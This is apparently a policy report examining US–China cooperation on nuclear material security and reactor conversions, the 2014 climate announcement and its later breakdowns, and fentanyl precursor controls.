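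The two countries have agreed on little in arms control. Both signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but neither has ratified it. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) cites figures of perhaps 600 warheads for China and about 5,200 for the United States. Beijing refuses to join arms talks with Washington and Moscow while its arsenal is so much smaller. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) argues that secrecy, distrust and the difficulty of verification will make it hard to go much beyond the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons any time soon.

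### What the laboratories taught

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that developed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He helped create the exchanges with China, so his account of them is well informed but also a defence of his own work.

American laboratories began training Chinese civilian specialists in 1984, the year China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories. They became the core of China's system for tracking nuclear material, which China first applied to its two nuclear power plants.

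Hecker first visited China in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Washington was paying to secure Russia's nuclear material, and Hecker wanted to know whether China needed similar help. He found security and safety "lax or non-existent" at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute in Beijing. That July the State Department approved exchanges with China's weapons laboratories.

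Chinese weapons scientists hoped for joint research in basic physics and were interested in making warheads safer. American officials worried about espionage and about China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. They limited the exchanges to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of material, and had a committee from six government bodies oversee them.

The main subject was how to protect, control and account for nuclear material. Guards and alarms keep outsiders away from it, while locks, seals and cameras limit what an employee can do unnoticed. Staff also measure the material regularly and compare the results with their records. Instruments can measure material in a sealed container by detecting its radiation, so nobody has to open the container. If the records list 10 kilograms and the instruments measure 9.8, someone has to explain the difference.

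Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 scientists from both countries spent a week at the Beijing institute showing Chinese officials and nuclear managers how these measures work as a single system.

### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. In 1998 a House committee led by Christopher Cox, which was investigating sales of missile technology, took up the case. It concluded in January 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. The government fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, and later held him in solitary confinement. It never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

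A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also asked the government to assess the value of scientific contacts for safety and nonproliferation.

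There was espionage, but Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations against Los Alamos. The informant came forward a year before the first workshops, so the workshops cannot have been the source of what he handed over. Earlier visits remain a possible source, because Chinese scientists had been touring American laboratories since the 1970s.

The exchanges stopped anyway. Congress and American agencies discouraged contact, and Beijing broke off all dealings with the US Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

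An attempt to restart the cooperation failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted Washington to state in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US weapons laboratories, tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get this wording approved, but George W. Bush's officials would accept only "legal". A Chinese colleague told Hecker that Qian would not give way because the Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists at home, where even some of their relatives believed they owed their success to theft.

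Civilian work did resume, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. China's weapons scientists mostly stayed out of this work. They had been working with Russia's weapons laboratories since the early 1990s, and in 2020 the head of the Chinese laboratory wrote to two of those laboratories about their continuing cooperation.

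### The summits and the training centre

Barack Obama began the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010, and leaders met four times by 2016. The summits relied on voluntary pledges from each government. China was one of several countries that promised in 2010 to build a centre for training people to protect nuclear material. Obama and Hu Jintao agreed in January 2011 that their countries would build China's centre together, and it opened on 18 March 2016, shortly before the last summit.

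The centre is in a science park 35 kilometres from Tiananmen Square. It trains people from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders, respond to an attack and stop smuggling, according to Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The State Nuclear Security Technology Center, a Chinese state body, has run it since it opened. The two governments also began an official dialogue on nuclear security in 2016.

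### Removing bomb-grade fuel from Ghana and Nigeria

China had sold small research reactors to Ghana, Nigeria, Syria, Pakistan and Iran. Each produces about 30 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as a dozen electric kettles, and scientists use them to analyse samples and train students. But the fuel was about 90 per cent uranium-235, which is weapons-grade.

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and a bomb made from it would be impractically large.

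Converting a reactor means redesigning its core to run on low-enriched fuel. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains 900 grams of uranium-235. Nigeria's new fuel is enriched to only 13 per cent, so supplying the same 900 grams takes about 7 kilograms of uranium, and somewhat more in practice because the other uranium absorbs neutrons. To fit the extra uranium in the same small space, the designers used a denser fuel, uranium dioxide.

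The IAEA began coordinating research on these conversions in 2006, and China converted one of its own reactors first, in 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2018). Ahmed and Jonah (2018), in *Conversion of Nigeria's MNSR And Lessons Learned From Operator Perspective*, describe the work from the Nigerian side. It went roughly as follows:

1. In 2015 and 2016 Nigeria signed contracts with two American laboratories, one for the conversion and one for removing the old fuel, and asked the IAEA for help.
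2. China made and tested the new fuel, which reached Nigeria at the end of October 2018, according to the IAEA.
3. The team took out the old core, loaded the new one and tested it at almost no power. The reactor reached full power in early December.
4. IAEA inspectors and experts from the United States, China, Russia and the Czech Republic watched as workers loaded the old fuel into a shielded cask. A cargo plane then flew it to China.

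About one kilogram of highly enriched uranium left Ghana on 28 August 2017, according to NNSA (2017), and slightly more than one kilogram left Nigeria in December 2018. Davenport points out in *Nigeria Ships HEU to China* that each shipment was far too small to make a warhead. NNSA (2018) counts more than 6,725 kilograms of weapons-usable material that it has removed or accounted for worldwide, so the two shipments together were about 0.03 per cent of the total.

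Even small amounts of nuclear fuel mattered, because a thief could combine fuel from several places. The Pulitzer Center's *The U.S.-China Nuclear Rapprochement* (2017) describes years of quiet planning to keep the Ghanaian fuel from terrorists in a region where the jihadist group Boko Haram was active.

In 2018 China and the United States said they would keep working through the IAEA to convert the remaining reactors. After the Nigerian conversion, reactors in Pakistan, Iran, Syria and China still used uranium enriched to 90 per cent, according to *Conversion of the Nigerian MNSR to Low Enriched Uranium Fuel*. It is unclear whether anyone has converted another since.

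### When rivals share safety technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied why the United States has shared some nuclear safety technology with its rivals and withheld the rest. As Hatz (2025) summarises in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding argues that sharing depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. One country can explain a simple idea to another, but sharing a complex system requires their engineers to work closely together. That work may expose each side's secrets, so governments allow it only when they trust each other a good deal.

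Permissive action links are locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The basic idea is easy to explain, and American officials described it to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Modern versions are much harder to share because the lock sits deep inside the warhead, where a thief cannot easily bypass it. To help another country fit one, engineers would have to learn how its warhead works and might reveal something about their own.

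China asked for help with these locks in the early 1980s, when Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited its nuclear test site. Agnew took the request to Washington, but Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. He thought this very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected China might have got help from Russia instead.

In the 1990s the United States worked closely with Russia's weapons laboratories but kept warhead safety out of its programme with China. This fits Ding's theory, though trust was not the only difference. Washington had a more urgent reason to help Russia, where political and economic turmoil put nuclear material at risk. American and Russian scientists also worked as equals, whereas China had more to learn from the exchange, having carried out about 45 nuclear tests to America's 1,054.

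The reactor conversions suggest that complexity matters for cooperation mainly when the work exposes secrets. The conversions took years of close technical work, but a small research reactor contains little that either government needed to hide. The fuel also went back to the country that had made it.

### What still runs in 2026

The training centre still operates, but NTI says strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security, and Thorpe says official channels are down. Neither gives a date, so it is unclear when the official dialogue last took place. The weapons laboratories have never resumed the exchanges that ended in 1999.

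Unofficial talks continue. NTI and two Chinese organisations, one of them the state body that runs the centre, have brought experts from both countries together several times since 2018. The most recent meeting, held at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, covered the security of new reactor designs, attacks on nuclear plants in wartime and the use of AI to guard nuclear sites. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a separate Stanford University programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 until the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it.

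Few in Washington support doing more. In a recent report, a House committee accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research. Hecker finds the report alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.

### Results on the four tests

Nuclear security work led to small changes in behaviour that outsiders can measure. Two countries gave up their last known highly enriched uranium, and China improved security at civilian sites. Hecker believes the lessons also reached China's military sites, but he admits that nobody on the American side knows to what extent, because the Americans lost direct contact after 1999.

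The cooperation survived several changes of administration. Bush's officials continued the civilian work. The shipments from Ghana and Nigeria grew out of Obama's summits and took place under Trump, while American health staff were leaving Beijing. The reactor projects may have lasted better than the health work because they had a fixed goal and the IAEA coordinated them.

Nuclear security cooperation survived some crises in the wider US–China relationship but not others. The laboratory exchanges collapsed after the first serious accusation of spying. The Nigerian shipment went ahead during the trade war, but official engagement ended as the rivalry worsened afterward.

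China has kept the training centre open for a decade since the United States helped build it, so it appears to value the centre itself. China's weapons scientists had mainly wanted research partners, but the United States would not take on that role, and they already had another partner in Russia.

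## What did the 2014 climate deal change, and why did joint work stop?

In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced in Beijing what each country would do about its greenhouse gas emissions. The announcement eased a long dispute over whether developing countries should make such pledges, and it made the Paris Agreement of 2015 easier to reach. Joint work has since broken down in 2017 and 2025, because Donald Trump took office, and in 2022, because Beijing suspended it over Taiwan. China kept building wind and solar power whether or not the two countries were cooperating. The United States missed its 2014 target by a wide margin.

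### Why the talks were stuck

In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set general aims and divided the world into developed and developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave emissions targets only to the developed countries. Todd Stern, Obama's climate envoy, calls this division a "firewall". In a Georgetown University interview, *Todd Stern* (2019), he contrasts it with the ozone treaty, under which developing countries took on similar duties ten years after the rich ones. Kyoto set no date for developing countries to take on targets, and it had no rule for moving a country to the other group as it grew richer.

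Both sides had a reasonable case. China argued that rich countries had caused most of the warming and that its emissions per person were far below American ones. American senators replied that a treaty could not work if it exempted a country whose emissions were rising so fast. A few months before Kyoto, the Senate passed a resolution against any agreement that would hurt the American economy or exempt developing countries. Bill Clinton never asked the Senate to approve the treaty, and George W. Bush abandoned it. Kyoto covered only about a quarter of the world's emissions, and around 2006 China overtook the United States as the largest emitter.

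The two sides also disagreed about what a fair target would measure. Suppose a fast-growing country emits 100 units today and would emit 160 in ten years without new policies. If it limits emissions to 130 instead, perhaps at great expense, they will be 30 units lower than projected but still 30 higher than today. A rich country with a stable economy can promise an actual reduction. Stern accepted that the two groups of countries would have different kinds of targets, but he rejected binding rules for one group and voluntary ones for the other.

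### Copenhagen

Governments had set a December 2009 conference in Copenhagen as their deadline for a better agreement. Developing countries refused binding targets, and the United States would not accept them unless China did too. Denmark, the host, proposed that leaders make political commitments first and leave the legal ones for later. Someone leaked the Danish draft in the first days of the conference, which infuriated countries that had not seen it. For more than a week most developing countries stayed away from the small meetings the Danes tried to arrange.

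On the last day, Obama went looking for China's premier, Wen Jiabao, and walked in unannounced on his meeting with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Within about an hour, Wen had agreed that China would submit its target to the UN instead of merely announcing it at home, and would let other countries examine its emissions reports. China had always resisted both. According to a University of Chicago account of Stern's book, China's climate negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, jabbed the air and shouted, and Wen told Obama that what Xie was saying was not important.

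The full Copenhagen conference would not adopt the Copenhagen Accord and only "took note" of it. The conference produced no treaty, but the accord already had the main features of the Paris Agreement, in which countries choose their own targets and let others look at the results.

### Nine months of secret talks

Stern and Xie became friends over the following years and visited each other's home towns. In January 2014 John Kerry, the Secretary of State, asked Stern what they could do to follow up the previous year's Sunnylands agreement on HFCs. One of Stern's staff suggested that the two presidents announce their targets for the Paris conference together, a year early, when Obama visited Beijing that November. Goodell, in *How a deal was sealed*, reconstructs what followed, largely from American accounts:

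- February: Kerry and Stern raised the idea in Beijing. The Chinese were interested but not eager.
- March: Obama wrote to Xi to press for a climate agreement.
- June: The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would cut emissions from power plants by 30 per cent by 2030. Congress was not going to pass a climate law, so this was the best proof of American intentions that the negotiators had.
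- July: Officials spent a day in Beijing discussing what different cuts would cost. The Chinese thought a deal might have to wait until 2015.
- September: Obama wrote again. Xi stayed away from a UN climate summit in New York, but he sent Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli, who told Obama that Xi had decided to go ahead.
- Late October: China offered to stop its emissions rising by 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but the Communist Party's top leaders had already approved that one.
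- November: The two sides settled the wording the day before the summit began. China agreed to publish an internal goal for clean energy, and the United States accepted language that kept the distinction between developed and developing countries.

Negotiating privately before the leaders met suited Beijing better than the Copenhagen talks had. Peggy Liu, who founded a clean-energy group in Shanghai, said in comments published alongside Goodell's article that Chinese officials do not like to haggle over commas in front of heads of state. When Xi and Obama met in 2014, they had almost nothing left to negotiate, and nobody had leaked the talks.

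In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the two presidents called climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity". The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and non-fossil sources to supply around 20 per cent of its energy by then. Neither promise was legally binding or formally conditional on the other. During the talks, though, each government could have refused to make a joint announcement if it thought the other's target was too weak.

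### How much of this was new?

The American target went further beyond existing policy than the Chinese one. According to the White House's same-day fact sheet, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, the United States would have to double the pace of its emissions cuts, from 1.2 per cent a year between 2005 and 2020 to 2.3–2.8 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025.

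However, the starting pace in the White House's comparison was itself a target. Obama had already promised to cut emissions to 17 per cent below the 2005 level by 2020. If 2005 emissions were 100 units, his old target meant 83 units in 2020 and the new one meant 72 to 74 in 2025. Obama could not get a climate law through Congress, so he had to meet both targets through regulation.

To meet its targets, China would need 800–1,000 gigawatts of new nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission power by 2030, the White House estimated, close to the total generating capacity of the United States. But China had already adopted the 20 per cent goal internally, and the White House expected Chinese emissions to peak before 2030 because of economic reforms and plans to clean up the air. The negotiations therefore seem to have changed what China was willing to say in public much more than what it planned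 to do. The public promise still had some value, because China had never before agreed to a peak and would now find it embarrassing to back out.

American opponents thought Obama had been fooled. Mitch McConnell, soon to lead the Senate, called the deal an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). The columnist Charles Krauthammer argued that China had promised almost nothing until 2030, but he overlooked the clean-energy goal, which China could meet only by starting to build immediately. Environmentalists objected, with better reason, that the two targets together were far too weak to hold warming to 2°C.

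### From Beijing to Paris

Under the Paris Agreement, every country is supposed to set its own target, submit a new one every five years and report its emissions under common rules, with some leeway for poorer countries. The agreement has no penalty for missing a target.

People who took part in the 2014 deal give it much of the credit for the Paris Agreement. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) describes joint American and Chinese leadership as a major contributor to the agreement. In a transcript from Brookings (2015), a Washington think tank, Stern's host says the 2014 deal "transformed the global landscape". Jairam Ramesh, a veteran Indian negotiator, is a more useful witness because India had been on China's side of the firewall. He told Goodell that Obama and Xi had "broke[n] the logjam" and set a higher standard for other countries.

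Governments had agreed on the format of national pledges before the 2014 deal, since the White House's fact sheet on it already used the UN's name for them, "Intended Nationally Determined Contributions". Obama and Xi showed that the biggest developing country would use this format alongside the biggest developed one. They also made the firewall less rigid by saying in their announcement that countries' responsibilities differ "in light of different national circumstances", and the Paris Agreement contains nearly the same words. Because circumstances change, this wording allows a country's duties to grow as it gets richer.

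In September 2015, the presidents issued another statement, setting out a common vision for the Paris conference (American Presidency Project, *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change*, 2015). China promised to start a national carbon market in 2017, but trading did not begin until 2021. Stern recalls in *Cooler Relations (I)* that when Obama and Xi met on the first day in Paris, Xi said climate change had become a "bright spot" in the relationship. Their negotiators were still arguing two days before the conference ended.

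On 3 September 2016, the United States and China formally joined the Paris Agreement at a ceremony in Hangzhou, China. The agreement could take effect only after at least 55 countries producing at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined, and these two produced about 38 per cent. It took effect on 4 November, four days before Americans elected Trump.

### Washington leaves, returns and leaves again

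In 2014 the political scientist David Victor wondered whether the deal was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement". It turned out to be closer to an Obama agreement. Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without Senate approval, which he could do partly because the targets were not binding. Trump could therefore leave without Senate approval too, and he announced in June 2017 that he would.

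The quick ratification of 2016 delayed Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. A country could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect and then had to wait another year, so the United States left only on 4 November 2020. Joint work stopped much sooner. The two governments' climate working group had presented its results at the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which Trump's administration scrapped in 2017.

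Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in February 2021 and made Kerry his climate envoy. Kerry and Xie issued a joint statement that April. In September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned Kerry that climate could not stay an oasis in a relationship that was otherwise a desert. Kerry and Xie issued a second statement in November, at the climate conference in Glasgow, promising a new working group and more effort on methane. In August 2022, Beijing suspended the climate talks and several other channels after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

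The talks restarted after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, but a new agreement took another year. Kerry and Xie met at Sunnylands in November 2023 and issued a statement that reaffirmed both 2021 documents (reproduced in USC US-China Institute 2023). The two governments started the working group and said that their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases, whereas China's 2014 pledge had covered only carbon dioxide. Both envoys, who had known each other for years, left their posts within months.

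Trump ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. This time it took only a year, and the United States left on 27 January 2026, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). It is the only country to have left twice. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, had also closed the State Department's climate office and dismissed the staff who worked on global negotiations.

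The administration then went further than in Trump's first term. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 international bodies and agreements, including the 1992 climate convention and the UN's climate science panel, according to Outlook India's *Trump Withdraws US From More Than 60 Global Institutions*. No country has left the convention before. The US will leave it on 27 February 2027, according to OKDiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*.

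This exit will be harder to reverse. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention without opposition in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would require another vote. Few people expect two-thirds of today's Senate to approve it.

The US government has also stopped acknowledging the danger. KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026) reports that the EPA now holds that greenhouse gases do not threaten human health and welfare. Trump calls climate change a hoax. In 2014 both governments said publicly that climate change was harming them. Only China still does, so climate change no longer meets the test for a shared threat, although the physical danger has grown. When China suspended talks in 2022, it had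 not changed its mind about the danger, which is one reason it could lift the suspension so easily.

### After the November 2026 conference

In June 2026 China's environment minister said the UN process "will not stop, or even slow down" because some countries were absent, according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026). Five months later the annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, ended without a joint political decision. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen.

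The United States sent no delegation to the COP31 climate talks in Antalya, but it is hard to say how much its absence mattered. The proposed deal failed because the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Governments adopted 46 narrower decisions, including on carbon markets and help for poor countries. China's foreign ministry said it was disappointed but saw no reason to lose faith in the process.

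There is no sign that the official US–China climate channel still works. The State Department's climate office is closed, so Chinese negotiators have no obvious US counterpart. Eighteen members of the US House of Representatives went to Antalya to argue for a return to the Paris Agreement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026), but they could not speak for their government.

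Trump and Xi's energy agreements now concern fossil fuels. In September the White House said China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China burns more than 4 billion tonnes a year, so the purchase matters more for trade than for the climate. On 19 November, while negotiators in Antalya were still arguing over fossil fuels, China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen to produce more refined petroleum. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) notes that their declaration contained no details or timetable.

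### What became of the pledges

| 2014 pledge | Latest position |
|---|---|
| US emissions 26–28 per cent below 2005 by 2025 | 18 per cent below in 2025 |
| Chinese carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 | peak expected before 2030 |
| About 20 per cent of China's energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | just under 20 per cent in 2024 |

The American figure is a preliminary estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group, which found that US emissions rose 2.4 per cent in 2025. The pledge was for net emissions, which subtract the carbon that forests absorb, so the exact shortfall depends on how one counts that carbon. Still, US emissions in 2025 were roughly at the level Obama had wanted them to reach by 2020. Semafor's *US emissions reductions fall short of Biden-era goals* (2026) reports a newer Rhodium forecast that emissions will be 27–41 per cent below 2005 levels by 2040. At the low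 end of that range, the country would reach its 2025 target about 15 years late.

Policy explains only part of the change in US emissions. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in 2016, and it never took effect. Power companies passed its 2030 emissions goal by 2019 anyway, because cheap gas and renewable energy had displaced coal. Emissions from transport and industry fell much less. In 2025 coal power rebounded as demand for electricity grew, and the Trump administration ordered some coal plants to stay open. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes that year, about 70 per cent of the combined increase in all the countries whose emissions grew, according to UN figures in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

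China is on course to keep both of its promises, and by 2024, six years before the deadline, it had nearly met the clean-energy goal. According to official figures, it had about 1,400 gigawatts of wind and solar power at the end of that year, up from roughly 120 a decade earlier. This increase is larger than the White House had thought China would need by 2030, although a gigawatt of solar panels produces far less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of nuclear power. In its latest outlook, summarised by Carbon Brief, the International Energy Agency expects China's energy emissions to peak before 2030 under current policies and to fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035.

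China's total emissions have not clearly peaked yet. Preliminary UN data reported in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* show that they rose again in 2025, though by much less than America's. China emits far more in total than the United States but less per person, and it could keep its modest promise to peak and still be the larger emitter.

China's next target is modest too. In September 2025 Xi pledged to cut net emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035, and raise the non-fossil share of energy above 30 per cent. Analysts cited in The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) consider the emissions target easy to reach. Xi did not say how high the peak would be, so nobody can yet work out how many tonnes China has promised to cut.

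### Does China's build-out count as cooperation?

Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, treats climate as an obvious field for renewed joint work. In *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, Sun points to the global effects of past US–China cooperation and argues that some risks require at least "parallel action by both sides". China's wind and solar farms might seem to be its half of that action.

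But, as with the stimulus spending of 2008, there is little sign that China acted because it expected the United States to do the same. In September 2020, when the United States was weeks from leaving the Paris Agreement and relations were at their worst in decades, Xi promised that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would be carbon neutral before 2060. Three months later he raised the 2030 goal for non-fossil energy to about 25 per cent. He announced the 2035 target while the United States was withdrawing from the agreement for the second time. If China's efforts had depended on American ones, they should have weakened in those years. China had its own reasons to continue, including cleaner air, less dependence on imported oil and a large export industry.

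That industry has become a source of rivalry. Even Biden's administration, which wanted China's help on climate, imposed a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024. China's new climate partnerships are with other countries. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports one example, a renewable-energy memorandum with Türkiye worth about $15 billion.

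The joint work may have influenced the form of China's later promises. The 2035 target covers all greenhouse gases, as the two governments agreed at Sunnylands, and China reports its progress under rules that Obama's negotiators spent years persuading it to accept. These are results of cooperation, but they are much smaller than the build-out, most of which is better described as national policy that happens to help everyone.

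### How the climate work does on the four tests

The clearest change in behaviour is that China now submits a target to the UN and lets other countries examine its reports, which it would not do before 2009. Nobody has shown how many tonnes of emissions the 2014 deal prevented. The number may be small, because China was already planning most of what it promised and the United States did not meet its own pledge.

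The cooperation has twice broken down after a change of US administration. It recovered after the first break because Biden could rejoin the Paris Agreement with a letter. Later presidents may find rejoining harder.

Climate cooperation held up somewhat better in a crisis. Beijing cut off the talks for about three months in a dispute over Taiwan, and the two governments took 15 months to reach another joint statement. That delay is tolerable for a problem that will last for generations, and Washington has withdrawn from climate cooperation for much longer periods.

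Politically, the 2014 deal gave Xi prestige, because he appeared as the American president's equal on a global issue. China kept its pledges after that moment had passed, and later strengthened them. The deal gave Obama an answer to Americans who said cutting emissions was pointless while China did nothing. That answer lost its value once the White House no longer wanted to cut emissions.

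## Why does cooperation on fentanyl start and stop?

Cooperation on fentanyl tends to start when China wants something from the United States, and to falter when China is disappointed or the two governments quarrel. The drug has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, while Beijing says China has no fentanyl problem. American fentanyl deaths have roughly halved since 2023. Chinese controls may have helped, but deaths began to fall before the two governments announced they were working together again.

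### From Chinese chemicals to American deaths

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and anaesthetic. It is about 50 times as strong as heroin, so a small parcel holds many doses. Vanda Felbab-Brown's *The Fentanyl Crisis* dates the illegal trade to 2012, when Chinese chemical traders began posting the drug to American dealers, who mixed it into heroin. In 2016 and 2017 China supplied 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from incoming shipments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

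The trade now has three stages:

1. Chinese firms sell precursors, the chemicals from which a drug is made, to criminal groups in Mexico.
2. The Mexican groups, chiefly the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels, turn the chemicals into fentanyl.
3. They smuggle the fentanyl into the United States.

Chinese suppliers of fentanyl precursors can look like ordinary businesses. Amarvel Biotech, a company in Wuhan, had a website, a marketing team and technical support. It promised "100 per cent safe delivery to Mexico" and offered to describe its shipments as engine oil, glue or paint, according to El Financiero's *Entrega 100% segura a México* (2026). Because the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could not count on Chinese police to help, it lured two employees to Fiji in June 2023 to sell three tonnes of precursors to a new customer, who was a DEA informant. Police arrested them, and a waiting DEA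 plane took them to New York.

Fentanyl does far more harm in the United States than in China. Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, killed 77,695 people in the United States in the year to June 2023. In testimony published by Brookings (2023), Felbab-Brown, who studies illicit trade, noted that China says it has no fentanyl abuse problem and regulates the drug purely to help Americans. This makes fentanyl the weakest of the seven cases as a shared threat. Beijing calls synthetic drugs in general a danger, but it treats fentanyl as an American problem.

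The trade is also tiny by the standards of China's chemical industry. Felbab-Brown estimates that all the precursors sold for synthetic opioids are probably worth only tens of millions of dollars. A crackdown would therefore cost China little, but China would have little to gain from it beyond whatever Washington offers in return.

### Why a ban on fentanyl misses its ingredients

Governments usually control drugs by adding them to a list, or schedule, one at a time. A chemist can then alter part of the fentanyl molecule to produce a similar drug that is not on the list. The UN's drug control board knows of 183 fentanyl-related substances with no legitimate use, and laboratories could make thousands.

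China's May 2019 rule defines fentanyl-related drugs by their shared chemical structure, so it covers variants that nobody has made yet. This was a big request from the United States, because China had to pass new laws to meet it and the United States had itself controlled the whole class only temporarily.

A rule based on fentanyl's structure does not cover precursors, because an ingredient doesn't have to resemble the finished drug. Many precursors also have legal uses in medicines and other products, so a government cannot simply ban them. It can control them one by one, but producers can switch to earlier ingredients. Suppose a producer turns chemical A into B, B into C, and C into fentanyl. If China controls C, the producer can buy B and do one more step. If China also controls B, the producer can buy A, which legitimate factories may need by the tonne. By May 2026, only seven fentanyl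 precursors were under international control.

China has long maintained that its police cannot act against people who sell chemicals that are not on its lists of controlled chemicals. But some Chinese sellers advertise in Spanish to criminal buyers and include instructions for making fentanyl, and Felbab-Brown argues in testimony for Brookings (2024) that China could still prosecute them for conspiracy or fraud.

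### Three bargains

Xi promised to control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class when he met Trump at the G20 summit in December 2018. China hoped Trump would drop his tariffs in return. The new rule did what the Americans had asked. The State Department reported in 2025 that almost no fentanyl had come directly from China since the rule took effect. But Chinese dealers found they could sell precursors to Mexico instead, and the cartels quickly expanded their own production.

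Trump kept the tariffs, and Biden did not ease the wider rivalry as China had hoped. Chinese enforcement weakened from 2020, and in August 2022 Beijing suspended cooperation altogether over Taiwan.

In 2023, Washington made this more embarrassing for China. It formed a coalition of nearly 100 countries against synthetic drugs, which China declined to join, and put China on its annual list of major drug-producing or transit countries. It also indicted Chinese firms for knowingly supplying cartels with chemicals that were not on any list.

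Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation on fentanyl in November 2023. The United States lifted sanctions on a Chinese forensic institute that it had accused of complicity in abuses in Xinjiang. China warned its chemical companies, closed some websites, and promised to control pill press exports and to help investigate money laundering. A joint working group met in January 2024, and that September China began controlling seven more substances. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, testimony to Congress by Liu (2026), describes a case from that November in which American prosecutors indicted the company Hubei Aoks and Chinese police arrested suspects and dissolved the firm. At the same time, the American side was cutting back, and in 2024 the DEA closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou, reportedly to save resources.

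In February 2025 Trump returned to tariffs, putting an extra 10 per cent on Chinese goods because of fentanyl, and in March he raised it to 20 per cent. China retaliated with tariffs, but in June it still finished adding the internationally controlled fentanyl precursors to its domestic list of controlled chemicals.

Trump and Xi struck the third bargain in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Takvim's *Trump ile Şi şimdilik anlaştı* (2025) reports that Trump promised to halve the fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent. China agreed to stop sending certain chemicals to North America. The next month it began requiring export licences for 13 chemicals going to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

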